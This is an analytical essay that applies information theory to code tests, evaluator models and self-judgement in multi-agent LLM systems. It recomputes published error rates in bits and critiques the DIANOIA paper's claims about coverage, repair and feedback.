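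Whether the tests or the evaluator is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Among 1,000 solutions, the tests accept 80 wrong ones and reject no correct ones, while the evaluator accepts 20 wrong ones and rejects 30 correct ones. The evaluator makes fewer mistakes in total, but the tests are better if rejecting a correct solution is more than twice as bad as accepting a wrong one.

*Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (Venkatesh, Gurushankar and Schamberg, 2023) discusses *deficiency*, Lucien Le Cam's measure of how far one source is from replacing another. The deficiency of the tests relative to the evaluator is based on the best imitation of the evaluator that uses only the test report. The evaluator and this imitation may accept correct solutions at different rates, and likewise wrong solutions. The deficiency is the larger of these two differences.

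The best imitation of the evaluator using the tests accepts 83.3% of the solutions that pass and none that fail. It accepts 83.3% of correct solutions and 16.7% of wrong ones, while the evaluator accepts 95% and 5%. Both gaps are 11.7 percentage points, so the deficiency is 0.117. When the evaluator is used to imitate the tests, the deficiency is 0.04. Relying on the tests instead of the evaluator therefore raises the expected loss by at most 0.117, and relying on the evaluator instead of the tests raises it by at most 0.04. Unlike a comparison in bits, these limits hold for any decision with losses between 0 and 1.

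The reversal applies only to Q*. The same evaluator can be better than the tests at predicting what the user wanted and worse at predicting whether the tests will pass.

### What a reviewer adds to the tests

A system doesn't have to choose between the two. The chain rule gives the information from both together:

I(Q; e, σ_v) = I(Q; e) + I(Q; σ_v | e)

The last term is what the evaluator adds beyond the test report. It is zero for Q_T because the report leaves no uncertainty. Any benefit from the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' MBPP experiments must therefore come from something other than identifying which proposals pass, such as advice on repair.

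The evaluator adds information about Q* whenever its verdict helps separate correct from wrong solutions that have the same test report. In the example, all 320 failing solutions are wrong, so the evaluator can help only with the 680 that pass. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, it accepts 570 of the 600 correct ones and 4 of the 80 wrong ones. Together, the tests and the evaluator then supply 0.845 bits, or 87% of H(Q*).

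The evaluator supplies 0.690 bits alone but adds only 0.230 bits to the tests, because the tests have already caught most of the wrong solutions. It adds still less if it misses the same faults as the tests. If all 20 wrong solutions it accepts also pass the tests, it adds 0.147 bits. Its error rates are the same in both cases, so measuring the evaluator alone can't show how much it will add to the tests.

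Two signals can also provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. In the customer list example with evenly split preferences, the program's sort order alone carries no information about whether its user will be satisfied, and neither does the order the user wants. Together they determine whether the user will be satisfied, so two signals of 0 bits each combine to supply 1 bit. Venkatesh and colleagues describe methods that split information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and this bit would be entirely synergistic. They point out that researchers still don't agree on how to define the split.

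Combining the signals carelessly loses some of this information. If the system reports only whether both the tests and the evaluator accepted a solution, the information falls from 0.845 bits to 0.780. This single verdict doesn't separate solutions that failed the tests, which are certainly wrong, from those that only the evaluator rejected, 28% of which are correct.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, use Blackwell's order to make the general point that any vote or debate among agents is a garbling of their combined information, so it can't be better than a decision based on all of that information. They approximate such a decision by multiplying the probabilities that the agents assign to each answer. The product is exact if the answers have equal prior probabilities and the agents' information is independent given the true answer. If their information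 overlaps, the product is overconfident because it counts the same evidence more than once.

### Verifiers that share their evidence

Overlap also limits what a system can gain by adding more verifiers. In Aksu's example, a solver is correct 55% of the time, and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. After one verifier accepts an answer, the answer has an 83.0% chance of being correct. If five verifiers accept it and their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, the chance rises to 99.9%. If the other four always repeat the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 83.0%.

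*Odds Law* also proves a general ceiling for verifiers that all base their verdicts on the same evidence Z, possibly with some randomness of their own. Together, their verdicts supply at most I(Q; Z) bits about Q, and no decision based on them can be more reliable than the best decision based on Z. This again follows from the data processing inequality, applied to the whole set of verdicts. For example, if a hundred evaluators read only the report from the incomplete test suite, their verdicts together can't supply more than the report's 0.616 bits about Q*.

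The ceiling is much less restrictive when the evaluators can read the program. If the program and the task description together determine quality, then I(Q; Z) equals H(Q), and the theorem allows even a single evaluator to be perfect. In practice, evaluators would still make mistakes because they don't do all the necessary computation, which the theorem doesn't account for. A second evaluator with the same evidence may help if it works out something the first one missed.

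Adding evaluators can't compensate for incomplete evidence. In the original customer list example, with its 80/20 split, any number of evaluators could read the program and the request and debate them at length without gaining more than 0.278 bits of information.

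## How much evaluator models and self-judgement reveal

In Yang and colleagues' ranking, execution feedback keeps 100% of the available information about quality, evaluator models keep 75–85%, and the self-judgement in their worked example keeps 46%. They call the range for evaluator models empirical but give no data for it. The accuracy figures they report for their own evaluator on one benchmark imply that its verdicts kept only about 25%.

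### The evaluator in the DIANOIA experiments

The evaluator judged solutions to GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems. Its precision was 94.0% and its recall 86.6%. If "correct" is the positive class, this means that 94.0% of the solutions it accepted were correct, and that it accepted 86.6% of the correct solutions.

Converting these figures into bits also requires the pass rate, which the paper doesn't give for the judged solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that wrote them, solves 83.6% of the problems on its own, so that is a reasonable estimate of the pass rate.

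Among 1,000 solutions, 836 are then correct and 164 are wrong. The evaluator accepts 724 of the correct solutions and rejects 112, so its false rejection rate β is 112/836, or 13.4%. Correct solutions make up 94% of those it accepts, so it accepts 770 in total, of which 46 are wrong. Its false acceptance rate α is therefore 46/164, or 28%.

Before the verdict, the uncertainty is 0.644 bits. An accepted solution has a 94% chance of being correct, which leaves 0.327 bits. A rejected solution has a 112/230 chance of being correct, or 49%, which leaves almost exactly 1 bit. On average,

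H(Q | σ_v) = 0.770 × 0.327 + 0.230 × 1.000 = 0.482 bits

so the verdict supplies 0.644 − 0.482 = 0.162 bits, or 25% of H(Q).

The self-judgement in the paper's example has α = 0.1 and β = 0.15. At a pass rate of 83.6%, it would supply 0.259 bits, or 40%, which is more than the evaluator supplies and reverses the claimed order. Yang and colleagues invented those two error rates as an illustration, so the comparison isn't evidence that self-judgement is better, but it does mean that the paper's percentages for self-judgement and evaluators don't fit the one evaluator it measured. The paper also doesn't prove that evaluators rank above self-judgement, so that claim depends on measurements like this one.

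One of the calculation's three assumptions is a pass rate of 83.6%. The judged solutions may have had a different pass rate, because they came from prompts that gave the model different roles. With precision and recall held fixed, the evaluator does better than the invented self-judgement only if the pass rate is below about 68%. At a pass rate of 90%, the evaluator would keep just 10%.

Another assumption is that "correct" is the positive class. If "wrong" is, the evaluator catches 86.6% of wrong solutions and rejects only about 1% of correct ones, so it keeps 69%, which is much better but still below the claimed range. This reading is less likely given that the system's reviewers, who see the evaluator's report, misjudged 17.5% of GSM8K solutions. The evaluator is wrong on about 16% of solutions if "correct" is the positive class and 3% if "wrong" is, and it would be odd for reviewers to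 do so much worse than the report they see.

The calculation also ignores the evaluator's confidence score, which could add information. But even if that score perfectly separated correct from wrong solutions among those the evaluator rejected, the total would rise only to 61%. To keep 75–85% at this pass rate, an evaluator equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions could misjudge only about 2–3% of each.

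Accuracy is again a poor guide. The evaluator is right on about 84% of solutions, but accepting every solution would be right on 83.6%.

### Other published error rates in bits

The same steps work for any study that lets us recover p, α and β. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 judge proposed answers to several kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, an answer must be an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24. In graph colouring, it must give each point of a network a colour so that no two linked points match. In Mystery Blocksworld, it must be a plan for stacking blocks, with meaningless names for the actions. A short program can check any of these answers without error.

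Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied systems in which a cheap model answers every question and a verifier sends doubtful answers to an expensive model. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, 39% of the cheap model's answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acting as verifier, accepted about 5% of the wrong answers but rejected 46% of all answers, which means it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

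| Judge and task | Pass rate p | α | β | Information | Share of H(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: evaluator, GSM8K | 83.6% (inferred) | 28% | 13% | 0.162 bits | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues: invented self-judgement | 83.6% (same) | 10% | 15% | 0.259 bits | 40% |
| Stechly and colleagues: GPT-4, Game of 24 | 25.1% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.306 bits | 38% |
| Stechly and colleagues: GPT-4, graph colouring | 23.6% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 0.001 bits | 0.2% |
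| Stechly and colleagues: GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 20.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 0.005 bits | 0.7% |
| Rajput and colleagues: GPT-4.1, hard MATH problems | 61% | about 5% | about 15% | about 0.52 bits | about 54% |

The rows differ in task, model and pass rate, so the table doesn't show whether evaluators are better than self-judgement. The results vary widely, but none of the measured judges comes near 75%. The GPT-4.1 row is imprecise because its α is estimated from only about 78 wrong answers and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

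GPT-4's verdicts on graph colouring were nearly worthless. They were right for 72.4% of the 500 colourings, but rejecting every colouring would have been right more often. GPT-4 accepted only 30, and 5 of those (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of the ones it rejected.

### When a model can judge its own answers

Stechly and colleagues also let GPT-4 act on its verdicts. It proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if the verdict was "incorrect", for up to 15 rounds. They compared this loop with a single attempt and with a loop in which an external checker reported only whether each answer was right.

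| Task (100 problems each) | Single attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4's high false rejection rates explain the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. It found some correct answers but rejected nearly all of them and replaced them with worse ones. Blocksworld, the version with ordinary action names, was the exception. The table of bits omits Blocksworld because its published figures conflict. The separate error counts add up to 88 mistakes in 500 verdicts, while the stated accuracy implies 141.

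The Game of 24 is more puzzling, since GPT-4's verdicts kept 38% of the information. One reason is that the loop used harder puzzles, on which only 5% of first attempts were correct. If the error rates stayed the same, an accepted expression would have a 29% chance of being right, compared with 72% at the pass rate in the table. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so it would often stop at a wrong answer.

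GPT-4 had all the information it needed to check answers to such puzzles, but it often failed to carry out the steps correctly. Many researchers had expected self-judgement to work here because checking an answer takes far fewer steps than finding one. GPT-4's comments on colourings mentioned links that were not in the network. Given expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes calculated the right value and still rejected the answer.

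More recent models do much better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them answer a question, then review and revise their answer without outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT, a puzzle where the goal is to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. As with graph colouring, answers are hard to find but easy to check.

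| Model | SAT, before and after revision | Expert multiple-choice questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose in both columns, but the models kept their correct answers far more often on SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its correct SAT answers and fixed about 73% of the wrong ones. On the expert questions, only 23% of its correct answers stayed correct after revision and 12% of its wrong answers became correct, so whether the revised answer was right depended only weakly on whether the original was. Its score still rose because it started with few correct answers and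 many wrong ones.

Each correct answer that a model replaces with a wrong one is a false rejection, so Haiku's false rejection rate on the expert questions was at least 77%. The published results give no such minimum for false acceptances, because a model may rightly reject a wrong answer and then produce another wrong one. The results of these experiments therefore cannot be converted into bits.

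Stav and colleagues studied which tasks benefit from revision. They used two models to score the subtasks of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, on how much reasoning each needs and how easy its answer is to verify. Accuracy gains from revision were larger on subtasks with higher scores on either property, with rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for verifiability. On subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, accuracy tended to stay the same or fall.

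The effect of revision also depends on the model. In Codenames, a word-association game, four models improved after revision, but Haiku's score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good. Mistral Large scored close to zero on Wordle and revision didn't help, perhaps because it was too weak at the game to recognise a better guess.

These gains may not all come from self-judgement. Revision also gives a model more time to think, and the study doesn't compare it with answering the question again from scratch. The low rate of lost answers on SAT is better evidence of self-judgement, because a model that ignored its first answer would lose many correct ones. On tasks like SAT, current models can evidently tell quite well whether their answer is right. These results don't fit the idea that self-judgement has one fixed level of reliability,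 below that of any evaluator.

### What a yes or no verdict leaves out

A dedicated evaluator may differ from self-judgement only in its prompt. Yang and colleagues ran their multi-agent systems on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their evaluator was probably the same model that wrote the solutions. Studies have found more substantial ways to improve evaluators than changing the prompt, such as using more of what the model has already computed.

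Before a model answers "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each word, but the written answer doesn't show whether "yes" had a probability of 51% or 99%. Suppose that an evaluator gives 40% of solutions a 95% chance of being correct, another 40% a 55% chance, and the remaining 20% a 5% chance, and that these estimates are accurate. The probabilities provide 0.396 bits of information about whether a solution is correct. If the evaluator says "yes" to everything above 50%, its verdicts provide only 0.258 bits, because they no longer distinguish solutions with a 95% chance from those with a 55% chance.

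Gulati and Wunder (2026) make the same point about ranking in *Auditing the Judge*. Someone who can review only a few answers needs to know which are most likely to be wrong, and yes-or-no verdicts produce too many ties to show this. They therefore use the probability of "yes" as their baseline and consider the written verdict a poor substitute.

They then tested whether the model's internal activity reveals more than its probability of "yes". They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on examples labelled correct or wrong. The probe reads the model's activations while the model judges an answer. With three open models and two mathematics benchmarks, they sent the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review. In all six combinations, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the probability of "yes" did.

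By the data processing inequality, a verdict can't contain more information about quality than the internal state that produced it, and these results suggest that it often contains much less. But the probe needs labelled examples from the same kind of task. Its ranking got worse whenever Gulati and Wunder trained it on one benchmark and applied it to the other, although some technical settings also changed.

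Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, recover some of the lost information without any training. Their evaluator compares two attempts at a task and scores each on a scale of up to 20 levels. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable level, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, this led to ties in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead average over all the levels:

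score = Σ p(v) · φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to level v, and φ(v) is the number that the level stands for. For example, suppose the model puts 60% on level 18 and 40% on level 12 for one attempt, and 90% and 10% for another. An ordinary judge gives both attempts 18. The averages are 15.6 and 17.4, so there is no tie.

They measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one, and varied three features separately:

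| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores, from 1 level token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluation, from 1 pass to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three separate criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

If each of the two attempts is equally likely to be the successful one, and the evaluator is equally accurate in either case, 73.1% accuracy gives 0.160 bits of information about which attempt succeeded, and 78.3% gives 0.245 bits. A perfect evaluator would give 1 bit, so the improvement is useful but most of the information is still missing.

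Finer scores preserve distinctions that rounding would remove, but they give the verifier no new information about the attempt, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. Repeated evaluation averages out random variation between passes, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Separate criteria direct the model to different aspects of an attempt, so they may reveal something that a general question would not.

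### Training an evaluator to find errors

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained the evaluator itself. A model that can't find the error in a solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. They therefore had Qwen3-8B judge attempts with the reference solution in view, then trained the same model to give similar judgements without the reference, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts.

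In one test, Qwen3-8B proposed solutions to hard mathematics problems and revised them in response to the evaluator for up to 20 rounds. The untrained evaluator's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, so the rising scores did not indicate progress. When the trained and untrained evaluators accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained evaluator were about three to five times as likely to be correct.

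The difference was even larger on science questions. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy was 1.5% with no evaluator, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. These figures also reflect the evaluator's advice, so the comparison of accepted solutions is a better measure of its verdicts.

A trained evaluator with 1.7 billion parameters was about as useful in the loop as an untrained one with 8 billion. Both models receive the same problem and solution, so training improves what the evaluator can work out from them. Ranking feedback by type would place all evaluators at the same level, although one 8-billion-parameter evaluator can be several times as reliable as another.

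Training only on whether verdicts were correct helped very little. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because such labels show that a solution is wrong but not where the flaw is, so the model doesn't learn how to look for flaws.

### Shared blind spots

An evaluator can be fairly informative on average and still miss the errors that matter most. Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate GSM8K answers from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. The share of wrong answers it accepted (α here, β in their paper) rose from 12% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 55% for the model with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the three largest models.

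Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler errors, which are harder for a fixed evaluator to catch. Selection probably contributes too, because a stronger model answers the easy problems correctly, so its remaining errors are concentrated on hard problems that the evaluator may also get wrong. Some apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark's answer key. In any of these cases, an α measured on one model's solutions can be far too low for a stronger model's solutions.

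Stronger evaluators accepted fewer wrong answers. On hard MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 did this partly by rejecting many correct answers (see the table of bits). Each false rejection costs money in a system that sends rejected answers to an expensive model.

An evaluator's own verdicts can't reveal how many errors it misses. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3% according to the evaluator, but was between 14% and 32% when checked against the answer key. Anyone who relies on an evaluator therefore needs a sample of solutions whose quality they know from another source.

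Adding a second evaluator helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. The right measure is conditional mutual information, I(Q; V₂ | V₁), the number of bits that the new verdict, V₂, adds about Q once the first verdict, V₁, is known. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the next evaluator by this quantity, discounted for uncertainty and divided by the cost of the call.

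The GSM8K evaluator's verdict, for example, supplies 0.162 bits. A second evaluator with the same error rates would add 0.116 bits if its errors were independent of the first's, given whether the solution is correct. If it copied the first verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, its error rates would be unchanged but it would add only 0.040 bits, and if it always copied, it would add nothing.

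Disagreement between evaluators isn't a good substitute for this measure, because two evaluators that often disagree about correct solutions may still accept the same wrong ones. Estimating I(Q; V₂ | V₁) therefore requires a set of solutions of known quality, including a fair number of wrong ones that the first evaluator accepted.

Results from Rajput and colleagues suggest that choosing an evaluator from a different developer than the model that writes the solutions isn't enough to keep it from accepting wrong answers. In their study, an OpenAI model judged solutions from Alibaba's Qwen models and accepted 55% of the wrong answers from the 14-billion-parameter model. Using a different developer's model is often suggested because models with similar training may accept the same mistakes. Rajput and colleagues also recommend it, though they did not compare evaluators from the same family with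 those from other families.

### Evaluators that run their own checks

The ranking lists execution and evaluation as separate kinds of feedback, but an evaluator with access to a computer can run the solution. In AgentCoder, a system that Yang and colleagues use for comparison, one agent writes a program, another designs tests for it and a third runs them. The feedback therefore comes from executing tests that a language model designed.

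An evaluator can also rely on checks that it did not run itself. Kwok and colleagues describe two agents that had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other created a new database and never confirmed that the results matched on the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the missing check from the record of the agents' actions, without running anything.

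When an evaluator chooses an input t and runs the solution on it, the result r = E(τ, t) reliably shows what the program does on that input. The evaluator still has to judge what the program should have done. In the tuple exercise, running the program on an empty tuple would confirm the crash that a reviewer predicted, but it wouldn't show whether the user wanted an empty list instead.

The incomplete test suite from earlier, which wrongly passes 80 of 1,000 solutions and supplies 63% of H(Q*), can illustrate how much information such checks might add. Suppose an evaluator writes extra tests that catch half of those 80. If the expected results in those tests are all correct, the combined feedback supplies 0.755 bits, or 78% of H(Q*). If some are wrong and the tests also fail 30 correct solutions, the combined feedback supplies 0.689 bits, or 71%. The extra tests then add over half as much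 information as error-free ones would, but only if the system reports the two sets of tests separately.

These evaluators have no fixed place in the ranking, because how much they reveal depends on which tests they run. An evaluator that runs good tests can reveal more about intended quality than the tests supplied with the task, but one that tests only inputs on which the program obviously works adds almost nothing, however many runs it makes.

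A model can also misread the result of a run. In the MBPP experiments, the reviewers' judgements disagreed with the true result 5.8% of the time, even though the reviewers had the full test report, which contained all the information about whether a program was correct. If the mistakes were equally common for correct and wrong programs, and 76% of the programs were correct, the judgements kept only about 66% of that information. DIANOIA doesn't depend on the judgements alone, because its synthesiser also receives the test reports.

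## From information to better results: choosing and repairing solutions

Perfect feedback does not by itself produce a correct solution. If every program a model writes is wrong, testing can only show that they are all wrong. To get better results, a system has to choose a correct solution from several or repair a wrong one. Choosing requires only knowing which solutions are correct, while repair also requires some idea of what went wrong.

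### Sufficient for a verdict, insufficient for a repair

Two programs for the tuple exercise are wrong in different ways. One builds each pair with `tuple(x, y)` and crashes with a type error. The other uses Python's `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter tuple, so it returns (1, 7) and (2, 8) but leaves out (3, 7). Both receive the verdict "fail", which leaves no uncertainty about the quality of either.

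The two programs need different repairs, and neither repair would fix the other program. The program with the type error needs an extra pair of brackets, and the program that uses `zip` needs to repeat the second tuple.

Repair therefore needs its own definition of sufficiency. Let R be the edit that a solution needs, with the value "none" if the solution is already correct. A report is *sufficient for repair* if the solution adds nothing about R for someone who has the report:

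P(R = r | τ, e) = P(R = r | e)

This is the Bayesian condition from the proof of Theorem 3.5(a), with R in place of Q. Since R shows whether a solution is correct, any report sufficient for repair is also sufficient for quality. The two failing programs show that the converse is false.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 programs are correct, 300 need the brackets and 300 need the repetition. H(R) is then 1.571 bits. A pass/fail verdict supplies 0.971 bits, which is all the information about Q, but someone with a failing program still has to guess between two equally likely repairs. A report that includes the type error or the failed test also separates the two groups of failing programs, so it supplies all 1.571 bits. It can supply more than one bit because the one-bit limit on feedback applies to information about Q, not R.

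Most faulty programs can be repaired in many ways, so a practical definition of a sufficient report is based on success rates. A report is sufficient for repair by a particular model if no further detail would make that model's edits succeed more often. Sufficiency depends on the model because the program and the tests already imply which edits would work. A reader with unlimited time could work out a repair from these alone, while a weak model may be unable to use even a detailed report.

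### Coverage times efficiency

Yang and colleagues write a system's expected quality as a product:

E[Q] = C_K · η

*Coverage*, C_K, is the chance that at least one of K proposals is correct. *Efficiency*, η, is the system's accuracy divided by its coverage, so the equation is true by definition, as they acknowledge. If the system only chooses among proposals, η is the chance that it picks a correct one when there is one to pick. If it can also rewrite them, then

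η = P(correct | a proposal is correct) + r · (1 − C_K) / C_K

where r is the chance of success when every proposal is wrong. "Efficiency" can then exceed 100%. A system with 50% coverage that always picks correctly, and repairs half of the remaining cases, has an accuracy of 75% and an efficiency of 150%.

With complete verification, a system can run every proposal and return any that passes. It succeeds exactly when at least one proposal is correct, so η is 1 and accuracy equals coverage. If the proposals are independent and all tasks are equally hard, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

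The MBPP results allow a test of these assumptions. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 76.0% of the exercises with a single attempt, so three independent attempts should include a correct one 98.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues drew three solutions from the same prompt and used the test results to choose one. This method, called best-of-3, scored 78.4%.

A gap of 20 percentage points is too large to be chance, so at least one assumption is false. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the samples tend to succeed and fail together, the feedback is incomplete, or the system didn't use the feedback properly.

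It doesn't even show that one attempt influences another. Suppose the model always solves 72.8% of the exercises, never solves 20.8%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 6.4%. A single attempt then scores 76.0% and best-of-3 scores 78.4%, although the attempts at each exercise are independent. Across the whole benchmark, success on one attempt would have a correlation of 0.91 with success on another, only because some exercises are harder for the model than others.

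Other evidence points to the samples. The MBPP score comes from the same tests that the system uses to choose, so the feedback should be complete for test-defined quality. The tests are also the same for every model, yet best-of-3 helps some models far more than others:

| Model | Single attempt | Three independent attempts (calculated) | Best-of-3 | DIANOIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.0% | 98.6% | 78.4% | 84.6% |
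| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.4% | 99.0% | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 99.9% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.0% | over 99.9% | 93.8% | 96.8% |

Best-of-3 removed 73% of DeepSeek's failures but only about 10% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's and Gemini's. Faulty tests would not easily explain this difference. DeepSeek's scores also show that few exercises are impossible to pass.

### Did different roles improve coverage?

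DIANOIA gives its three proposers different instructions to raise coverage. The Minimalist uses the fewest steps, the Skeptic checks each step, and the Explorer looks for unusual methods. Yang and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.15 between two roles' successes on MBPP, so when one role failed on a problem, another was somewhat more likely than usual to solve it.

This figure is hard to reconcile with the other reported results. If each role is right 76% of the time, an average task has 2.28 correct proposals and 1.651 pairs in which both are correct. With those averages, all three roles can fail on at most 3.0% of tasks, so coverage would be at least 97.0%. Returning any passing proposal would then beat DIANOIA by more than 12 points.

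The paper also breaks down DIANOIA's correct outputs on MBPP. In 16.4% of them, the output matched a correct proposal. In 78.1%, the system wrote a new program although at least one proposal was correct. In the remaining 5.5%, every proposal had failed and the system repaired the failure. Since the system's accuracy is 84.6%, these repairs make up 4.7% of all tasks, more than the 3.0% on which all roles could have failed. The figures can be consistent if the roles are less accurate than the plain model. At 70% accuracy each, all three could fail on nearly 6% of tasks.

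The breakdown alone shows only that coverage was between about 80% and 95%. Counting the tasks with a passing proposal would narrow this range. If coverage was near 95%, DIANOIA turned many successes into failures by rewriting programs that already passed. A simple safeguard would be to keep a passing proposal and return it if the rewrite fails.

The evidence that roles matter is also weak. DIANOIA scored 84.6% with the three roles and 83.2% when all three proposers had the same prompt, and the confidence intervals overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that any structured set of roles beats identical prompts, but two of their role combinations scored lower than identical prompts, at 81.4% and 82.8%.

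Their performance theorem fares worse. Theorem 3.5(c) gives a "lower bound" on accuracy of

[1 − (1 − p)ᴷ] · [1 − ε₀^(K−1+S)]

where ε₀ is the reviewers' error rate and S is the number of rounds in which the system writes and tests a combined program. With the reviewers' 5.8% error rate, K = 3 and S = 3, the bound is 98.6%, 14 points above the accuracy that the system achieved. Even if we allow for the single reviewer that DIANOIA uses by default, by replacing the second factor with 1 − ε₀, the bound is 92.9%. The theorem assumes independent errors at several steps, and Yang and colleagues describe its results as best-case trends. A best case isn't a lower bound in the ordinary sense.

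### Where repair helps

DIANOIA beats best-of-3 for all four models in the table, so it does more than choose from a few samples. The ablations on MBPP, all run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, help to show why by switching parts of the system on and off.

| Proposers (K) | Reviewers per proposal (R) | Synthesis rounds (S) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 76.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 76.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 79.8% |
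| 1 | 1 | 3 | 81.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 81.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 83.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 85.8% |

The system scored 81.0% with one proposer and three rounds of synthesis, compared with 78.4% for best-of-3. Repairing one program was at least as effective as choosing among three, although the 2.6-point difference on 500 exercises could be due to chance.

With a single round of synthesis, adding a reviewer raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one proposer and by 2.4 points with three. Yang and colleagues attribute the reviewer's contribution to "information". But a review adds no information about Q_T once the test report is known, so the gain more plausibly comes from advice on repair, which concerns R.

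More computation could also explain part of the gain. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DIANOIA used nearly ten times as many tokens per MBPP task as a single attempt, and took 12.0 seconds instead of 1.5. Yang and colleagues treat its 6.2-point lead over best-of-3 as a measure of better aggregation, but the two systems also differ in their prompts, how much text they generate, and how many programs they test. A comparison with best-of-10 would be fairer.

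The gains from the system's three parts partly overlap. Measured separately, they add 5.2, 3.8 and 0.8 points, or 9.8 in total, while the full system adds 8.6. For example, a reviewer has nothing to repair on a task that extra proposals have already solved.

### Is information the limit?

Yang and colleagues argue that the fidelity of feedback limits what a system can achieve, and that DIANOIA therefore helps most on tasks with complete verification. Their results don't show this pattern clearly. AIME-2025 contains 30 competition mathematics problems, and VitaBench consists of long interactive tasks like those an assistant might do for a customer.

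| Benchmark | Feedback | Single model | DIANOIA | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Execution | 76.0% | 84.6% | 36% |
| BFCL-SP | Execution | 81.8% | 92.3% | 58% |
| GSM8K | Evaluator model | 83.6% | 91.1% | 46% |
| AIME-2025 | Evaluator model | 70.0% | 93.3% | 78% |
| VitaBench | Evaluator model | 29.5% | 45.0% | 22% |

The benchmark with the largest gain has no execution feedback, so the table doesn't establish that feedback leads to larger gains. It can't establish the opposite either, because that benchmark is also the smallest and VitaBench used a much larger base model. The paper makes its comparison with the strongest rival multi-agent system instead of the single model, and on that measure its system leads by 6.6 points on both MBPP and AIME-2025.

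Yang and colleagues predicted in advance that imperfect feedback would be the main limit on the VitaBench pass rate. The pass rate then rose by 15.5 points, which they regard as consistent with the prediction. But a rise in the pass rate doesn't show what limits it. To test the prediction, they would have to improve the feedback and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

On GSM8K, best-of-3 with an evaluator model choosing the answer raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0%. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it scored 83.8%, slightly below the single model's 84.2%. The difference is only about five problems out of 1,319, so best-of-3 may not have actually lowered accuracy. But the result suggests that the evaluator chose little better than chance, because picking one of three samples at random should match the single model on average.

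DIANOIA still reached 91.0% with the newer model, so a system can evidently improve a lot on GSM8K without an evaluator that is good at choosing solutions.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues corrupted the evaluator's evidence on the first 100 GSM8K problems before it reached the reviewers and the synthesiser. Accuracy was 92% with no corruption and stayed between 91% and 93% with up to 25% of the evidence flipped. At 30% it fell to 88%, four fewer correct answers than with no corruption, but this difference could be due to chance.

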